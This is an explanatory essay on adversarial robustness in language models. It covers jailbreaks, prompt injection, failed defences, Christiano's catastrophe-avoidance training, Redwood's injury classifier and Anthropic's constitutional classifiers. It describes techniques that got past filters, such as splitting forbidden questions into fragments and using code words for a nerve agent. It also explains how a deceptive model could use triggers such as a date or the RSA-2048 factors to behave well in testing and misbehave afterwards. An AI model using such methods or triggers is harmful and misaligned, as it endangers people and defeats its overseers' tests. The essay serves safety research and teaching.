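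A deeper difference is that jailbreaks have no budget limiting how far an attacker can change the input. Researchers limited changes to a photograph because the correct answer depends on the photograph, and replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct answer too. A chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the input, so a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt. This makes the goal simpler to state but much harder to work with, because adversarial training has to search a defined set of changes and a certificate has to cover one, and without a budget no such set exists.

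Researchers could invent a limit for jailbreaks, for example by allowing only a fixed number of added words. In a 2025 position paper, retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for a 2026 conference, Rando and colleagues recommend small formal problems like this to people seeking scientific understanding. They observe that the field has mostly skipped these and worked on the unlimited version.

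There is also no agreed test for whether a model has failed. Carlini and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if it contained a word from a list, which included a case where Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was joking and offered to help. Wei and colleagues read more than 5,000 answers themselves and needed an "unclear" category for cases such as a model explaining how to make a bath bomb when asked how to make a bomb.

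Most researchers now ask another language model to judge whether a jailbreak worked. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so researchers also have to measure whether it is still useful, and a chatbot has no single task on which to measure that. Developers also change commercial models without announcing it, so a second team may not be testing the same system.

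Finally, in a jailbreak the user wants the model to fail, so the attack doesn't need to look innocent to anyone. The user can keep trying, adjusting after each refusal. If the weights are public, the user can also retrain the model to remove its safety training. An attacker would gain nothing by retraining an image classifier to make it worse, but a jailbreaker only needs one harmful answer.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but argue that the worst case has barely improved. The title of their later paper looks too strong, since the companies that invest most in safeguards have made their models much harder to break. But the tests behind that finding measure how much effort known attacks take. Nobody can yet show that an easier attack doesn't exist, so the argument about the worst case still holds.

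### The same failed defences

Jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples more in how defences have failed than in the attacks themselves. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

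The defences included extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, filters, and secret tests to detect tampering. For one model trained on a collection of existing attacks, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues point out that image researchers had already learned that this kind of training doesn't work, and that adversarial training needs new attacks generated during training. For text, nobody has an attack that is both strong and efficient enough to do this.

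The most striking difference between jailbreaks and adversarial images is how attackers find them. For image classifiers, a short program that follows the gradient beats any person. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient attacks on text were still unreliable, and mostly relied on language models that propose an attack, receive a score and try again. In one version, they trained the attacking model on those scores with reinforcement learning, just as a policy is trained against a reward model.

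They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selection of cases, the people collectively succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but a defence has to withstand attacks from hundreds of people.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing these defences is more like computer security, where experts write each attack by hand for a particular system, than like research on adversarial images. This somewhat undercuts their statement that the problems are the same. The general lesson that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows about it still applies, but the tool that made such tests easy did not carry over.

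Some of the agreement between these papers comes from their overlapping authorship. Nicholas Carlini, who had spent years breaking defences against adversarial images, is an author of the 2023 paper on adversarial alignment and of Zou's, Rando's and Nasr's papers. People with that background would naturally notice the parallels. The four papers are therefore not independent opinions about how alike the problems are, though this doesn't make their attacks any less successful.

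### Instructions hidden in what a system reads

Many AI systems now read web pages, e-mails and files while they work for someone. Attackers can place instructions in that material, hoping the system will follow them, which researchers call prompt injection. For example, an attacker might send an e-mail that tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward private correspondence to a stranger.

This is much closer than a jailbreak to the threat that worried people in 2014. The user is honest and becomes the victim, like the passengers in a car that misreads a sign. The attacker controls only part of the input and may have to keep the user from noticing it. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues distinguished the malicious user from the malicious third party and noted that the third party may face stricter limits.

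The early text attacks lead more directly to prompt injection than to jailbreaks. The sentence Jia and Liang added to a passage caused a model to give a wrong answer to someone who had asked an honest question. In 2019, before chatbots could browse the web, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who edits a web page so that a search engine or home assistant gives a malicious answer.

Failure is also easier to define for prompt injection, because one can check whether the assistant sent the e-mail. Rando and colleagues agree but still count prompt injection among the problems that have become harder. A fair test needs a realistic environment with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, and almost any text the system reads could carry the attack. Most of the attacks are written by hand, and the attacker's only limit is again the space available on the page.

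Unlike a classifier that misreads a photograph, the language model usually reads the hidden sentence correctly. Its mistake is about whose instructions to follow, and it receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one stream of tokens. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try to make the distinction clearer. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. A standard set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

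## Can a system be trained never to fail badly?

Most defences against jailbreaks try to make failures rarer or harder to cause. Some alignment researchers hoped to go further and train a system that might make ordinary mistakes but would never, on any input, make certain disastrous ones. Adversarial training seemed a natural tool for this because it aims to improve worst-case performance.

### Learning with catastrophes

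Paul Christiano formalized this hope on 28 May 2016, the same month as his post on red teams. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In the model, an agent acts over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript, τ (tau), which records what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designers can consult an oracle, which judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. They may show it invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world. The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the observations were plausible and the agent made a terrible decision. After deployment, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single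 catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. Christiano judged a training method by its probability of catastrophe and by the reward the agent earns if no catastrophe happens.

If the oracle could answer unlimited questions, the designers could do this before every real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic transcript, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, update the agent, and go back to step 1.
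3. If the oracle finds none, let the agent act for real.

A competent learner can't repeat this loop forever. Christiano put the limit at the time it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free way of behaving, plus the number of episodes. The search in step 1 is difficult because an environment that sends the agent just 100 yes-or-no signals can send them in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰.

Christiano therefore replaced the exhaustive search with a second learner, an adversary that plays the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. When the adversary wins, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1. When the adversary loses, it gets a reward of −1. The agent acts for real only after the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row. The hope is that if a practised adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the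 real world can't either.

Christiano's scheme has the same nested structure as Mądry's adversarial training, but it has no perturbation budget and no original image to provide the correct label. The adversary may invent any plausible situation, and only the oracle can determine whether the agent has failed in it.

The approach therefore depends on the oracle's ability to recognize catastrophic behavior. A person could judge a weak system, but a powerful one might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. Christiano wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training. He also thought the approach had serious problems and couldn't work on its own.

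One reader questioned Christiano's assumption that some policies avoid catastrophe in every environment. If the oracle judges only outcomes, the assumption is false, because some environments end in disaster no matter how the agent behaves. The oracle therefore has to judge the agent's decisions, which is harder than recognizing a disaster.

### Three routes to the worst case

Christiano returned to the subject in February 2018. He thought the difficulty of getting good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning machine learning systems might turn out to be impossible. He made the task easier by setting aside benign failures, in which a system meets something unfamiliar and performs badly. He thought eliminating these was neither necessary nor possible, but he had some hope of eliminating malign failures, in which a system keeps acting competently while pursuing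 a goal nobody intended.

A pig labelled as an airliner is a benign failure by this definition. So are most of the errors that image researchers had spent years trying to remove, which suggests that their slow progress is weaker evidence about malign failures than it seems. The line between the two is blurry, though. Christiano's own counterexample was a system that optimises a slightly wrong model of what people want, much as a policy exploits a flawed reward model, and so turns ordinary errors into malign failures.

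Christiano's first technique was adversarial training, and his main worry was that failures get harder to find. Suppose the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to discover. A year of searching finds 23 failures, and a thousand times as much searching finds only about ten more. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure and may well trigger the failures that remain. Christiano suggested helping the adversary, for example by letting it see inside the model, or change some of the model's internal computation directly instead of having to find an input with the same effect.

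The second technique was verification, which means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour, as certified defences do for images. Such proofs are difficult for large networks, and Christiano saw another obstacle: nobody knows how to write down what "bad behaviour" means. He proposed using a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer as the definition, so that verification would transfer that model's reliability to a faster system.

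The third was transparency, or looking at what a network computes. Christiano argued that this should work better for malign failures than for benign ones. Training makes a network intelligent only in the parts it uses during training, so a competent betrayal has to rely on machinery that was already running on the training data, where researchers can examine it. But he warned that if researchers use transparency to decide what to train away, after many rounds only the failures people can't understand may remain.

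In March 2019 the AI company DeepMind (2019) described three similar approaches, adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification, for finding and removing bugs that tests of average performance miss. One commenter on Christiano's survey agreed that such techniques would remove some failures but doubted that they could guarantee there were none left. Even if an adversary found every way the agent could fail, it would be hard to know that it had found them all.

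### Inputs that nobody can construct

A more basic problem is that an adversary may be unable to build the dangerous input. Evan Hubinger, working at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, addressed this in his 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He considered how to ensure that a model always behaves acceptably, where acceptable behavior includes making honest mistakes and doing nothing useful.

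The worst case in the post is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training because it wants to get through training and intends to behave differently afterwards. Christiano had suggested that such a model could use RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge, to tell when training was over. The number is the product of two primes, which nobody knew in 2019 but someone was likely to publish eventually. The model could behave perfectly until it saw those primes in its input. Checking them takes one multiplication, but an adversary who wanted to trigger the different behaviour in training would first have to factorise the number.

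A model trained on a lot of web text could use a simpler trigger, behaving well until its input mentions a date later than any in its training data.

Christiano's proposal was to relax the adversary's task. The adversary no longer has to produce an input that makes the model misbehave. It only has to describe one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The post calls such a description a pseudo-input. The overseer then has to estimate how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. If α is a description and x an input the model meets in use, the training penalty is roughly

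max over α of P(x fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that x fits α).

Suppose one input in 100 million will contain the factors, and the model would misbehave on 90% of those. The chance of misbehavior on a given input is then 9 in a billion. That is small, but a system that handles a billion inputs would be expected to misbehave nine times.

The first factor also deals with unfair descriptions. An adversary might propose "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", a test no model could pass. Christiano had wanted to forbid such descriptions, while Hubinger's version lets the overseer give them a low probability.

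Estimating the second factor is the hard part, because nobody can write the input needed to test the model. The overseer would have to look inside the model, notice that it checks for the factors, and work out what it does when the check succeeds. The proposal therefore depends on transparency tools much better than those of 2019. The post also proposes building the overseer from copies of the model, with people involved, so the overseer might share the model's bad intentions. One suggested remedy is to use an older version of the model that people still trust.

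Hubinger's post on relaxed adversarial training proposes a research plan and reports no experiment. The plan also differs greatly from the image work, because its adversary succeeds by convincing an overseer that a failure would happen rather than by producing one.

### A story generator that must not hurt anyone

Researchers could test ordinary adversarial training, and in 2022 the Berkeley non-profit Redwood Research ran an experiment that Christiano had proposed. Its lead researcher, Daniel Ziegler, explained the idea behind it on the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Following Christiano, he split alignment into two main problems: judging whether a system's actions are good, and making sure that it never does something catastrophic. The experiment set the first problem aside by choosing a failure that people can recognise.

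Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, gave a fan-fiction language model three sentences of a story and had it write the next one. They defined a "catastrophe" as a continuation that introduced an injury to any character. A separate classifier with 304 million weights estimated the chance of an injury in each proposed sentence and rejected the sentence if that chance was too high. The language model then wrote another.

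The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Paid workers wrote examples by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
- The language model GPT-3 reworded those examples, and the team kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
- Workers rewrote examples with the help of a tool. It used the gradient to highlight the words that mattered most to the classifier, and when a worker clicked on a word, it offered replacements in order of how much they lowered the score.

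The third attack pairs a person with the kind of search that HotFlip automated, and the person makes sure the story still contains an injury.

The team set the threshold so low that the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.18% chance of describing an injury. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless examples. But the writer could always propose another sentence, and people who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked them about equally. The table compares the classifier before and after all three rounds.

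| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time for a worker to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time for a worker to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The baseline already did so well on them that 100,033 test examples weren't enough to tell the four versions of the classifier apart, and the best and worst differed by one miss. Adversarial training did help against attackers, who needed about twice as long to break the classifier. With the right tool, though, a person could still break the final version in less than half an hour.

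Ziegler and colleagues also found that the failures became milder. One sentence that got past the original classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in a small sample that got past the final version only implied that someone's father had already died. Most examples that got past the final classifier also got past the earlier ones, so the training seems to have fixed some errors without creating many new ones.

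The team announced the work in an optimistic blog post, but later wrote that its tone had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. They said they had fallen well short of their aim of a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. In follow-up checks, one team member needed about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the continuation to pass. The classifier had also barely learned from its adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of them as harmless, although most contained injuries.

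The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks and flag text written that way more readily. Image researchers had met the same problem with defences that resisted only the attack used in training. The team had also updated the classifier only once while workers were using the tool, so the workers could keep using the same few tricks. Because the team had asked for examples that scored as low as possible, the workers mostly wrote borderline cases rather than blatant ones.

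The team didn't regard the project as proof that the method fails, since their own choices might explain the result. Their most interesting criticism is that a small network will miss an injury in a sentence it doesn't understand, which is a failure of ability, the benign kind in Christiano's terms. The catastrophes that worry alignment researchers require skill, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding false information to its operators. A system capable of that should easily be able to avoid it if training gives it the right incentives. The team wanted future tasks in which only a capable model could fail. That hope is reasonable, but the deceptive model in Hubinger's post is such a system, and ordinary adversarial training can't trigger its failures.

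### Filters around commercial chatbots

Since 2025 Anthropic has used a similar design, with separate classifiers guarding a language model, on products that millions of people use. The goal is more modest than Redwood's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in one subject. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that someone without training would need reliable help with many steps in a row, so an occasional leaked answer matters much less than a method that always works.

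The name comes from the constitution, a written list of rules about what is allowed and what is not. For example, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. Programs then translate these, reword them or put them in the form of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers are trained on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the chatbot's answer as it is being written and can stop it mid-sentence.

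To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody found a single strategy that got it to answer all ten test questions even half as fully as an unguarded model would. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

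A second version was practical. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded chatbot for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Some of the successful methods were simple, such as asking the chatbot to call a nerve agent "water".

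The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the test looked only for universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on some of the questions also shows a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues justify ignoring partial success with a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a ten-step process. The chance of getting detailed answers about every step is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation suits a beginner who needs help with everything, but it is less reassuring about an expert stuck on one step. It also assumes that the steps are independent.

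*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks that came next. Some attackers split a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments scattered through computer code and told the chatbot to put them together. Others had it answer in riddles or code words that a classifier could not interpret from the answer alone. These tricks also made the chatbot less capable. On a difficult science test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one trick and 49% under another.

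The new design uses a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To save money, a linear probe first checks the chatbot's internal activity as it writes. The probe is a simple weighted sum, much like the panda classifier, and it costs almost nothing to run because it uses numbers the chatbot has already computed. Only the 5.5% of conversations that look suspicious go to the larger classifier. The table shows the four designs that Cunningham's team tested. A serious weakness is an attack that gets reasonably full answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Costs are relative to the 2025 design.

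| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Relative cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the last design were as easy to break as the first, attackers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding a universal jailbreak. But they hadn't found one for the third design either, and experts outside the bounty programme then did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

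In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with broader classifiers, which cover cyberattacks, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one is triggered, a weaker model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but far more often than with the narrow filter, and often to people with legitimate questions. Anthropic said it had accepted many false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic. Participants in an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

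The company called it "likely impossible" to prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aims instead to make them slow and expensive enough that its staff can notice an attack and stop it before anyone uses it widely. This aim gives up the central condition of Christiano's model, that even one failure is too many.

There are also mathematical reasons to think no filter can be perfect. In work presented in 2026, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University concludes that no general filter can decide for every agent and every environment whether the agent will be safe. Results of this type are usually proved by considering an agent that runs some computer program and does harm as soon as the program finishes. To judge the agent, the filter must know whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs. The result does not rule out filters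 that judge one answer of limited length or one restricted kind of agent. Nayebi recommends repeated audits, each small enough to finish in a reasonable time.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system passes every test. A critic can still object that a low failure rate in testing is no guarantee, and simple arithmetic shows how much the tests are worth. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests in a row all pass is

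(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails each test independently with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is about e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So if n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, and with 100,000 it is 0.003%. At a failure rate of 0.003%, a system that answers a million requests a day would fail about 30 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion requests would take about three billion clean tests.

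When a classifier fails some of its tests, the upper limit on its true failure rate rises. Redwood's final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, a rate of 0.08%, but by the same reasoning its true rate could be as high as about 0.26%. Random sampling is also expensive when failures are rare. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier this way would mean labelling some 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000. A worker using the attack tool found one for about $8.

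The limit of 3/n holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Redwood's tests on random stories therefore provide almost no evidence about how the classifier handles stories written to fool it. The limit also requires independent tests, and the 198,000 red-team attempts weren't independent, because people were trying variations on the same ideas. They found one weakness in the time they had, but someone with a new idea could find others.

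*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* puts the question in terms of use. Suppose a model passes n tests and then handles m requests of the same kind, and that before testing every failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in use is then

m / (n + m + 1).

After a million tests without a failure, there is a 1% chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 uses and a 50% chance in the next million. People use successful products far more often than anyone tests them, so testing is a poor guarantee against a failure that must never happen even once. If a single failure is survivable, the risk is much lower, because the chance of two or more failures in 10,000 uses is only about 0.01%. A company that can detect and respond to the first successful attack therefore needs much less testing than Christiano's model demands.

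The post also considers a model whose goal is to misbehave in use but which can't tell use from testing. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, rarely enough that it will probably pass the tests. If it passes, the chance that it misbehaves in use is m/(n + m), almost the same as for an accident. A model that can tell the difference, by checking the date or looking for the factors of RSA-2048, passes any number of tests, and the calculation puts no limit on its behavior afterwards.
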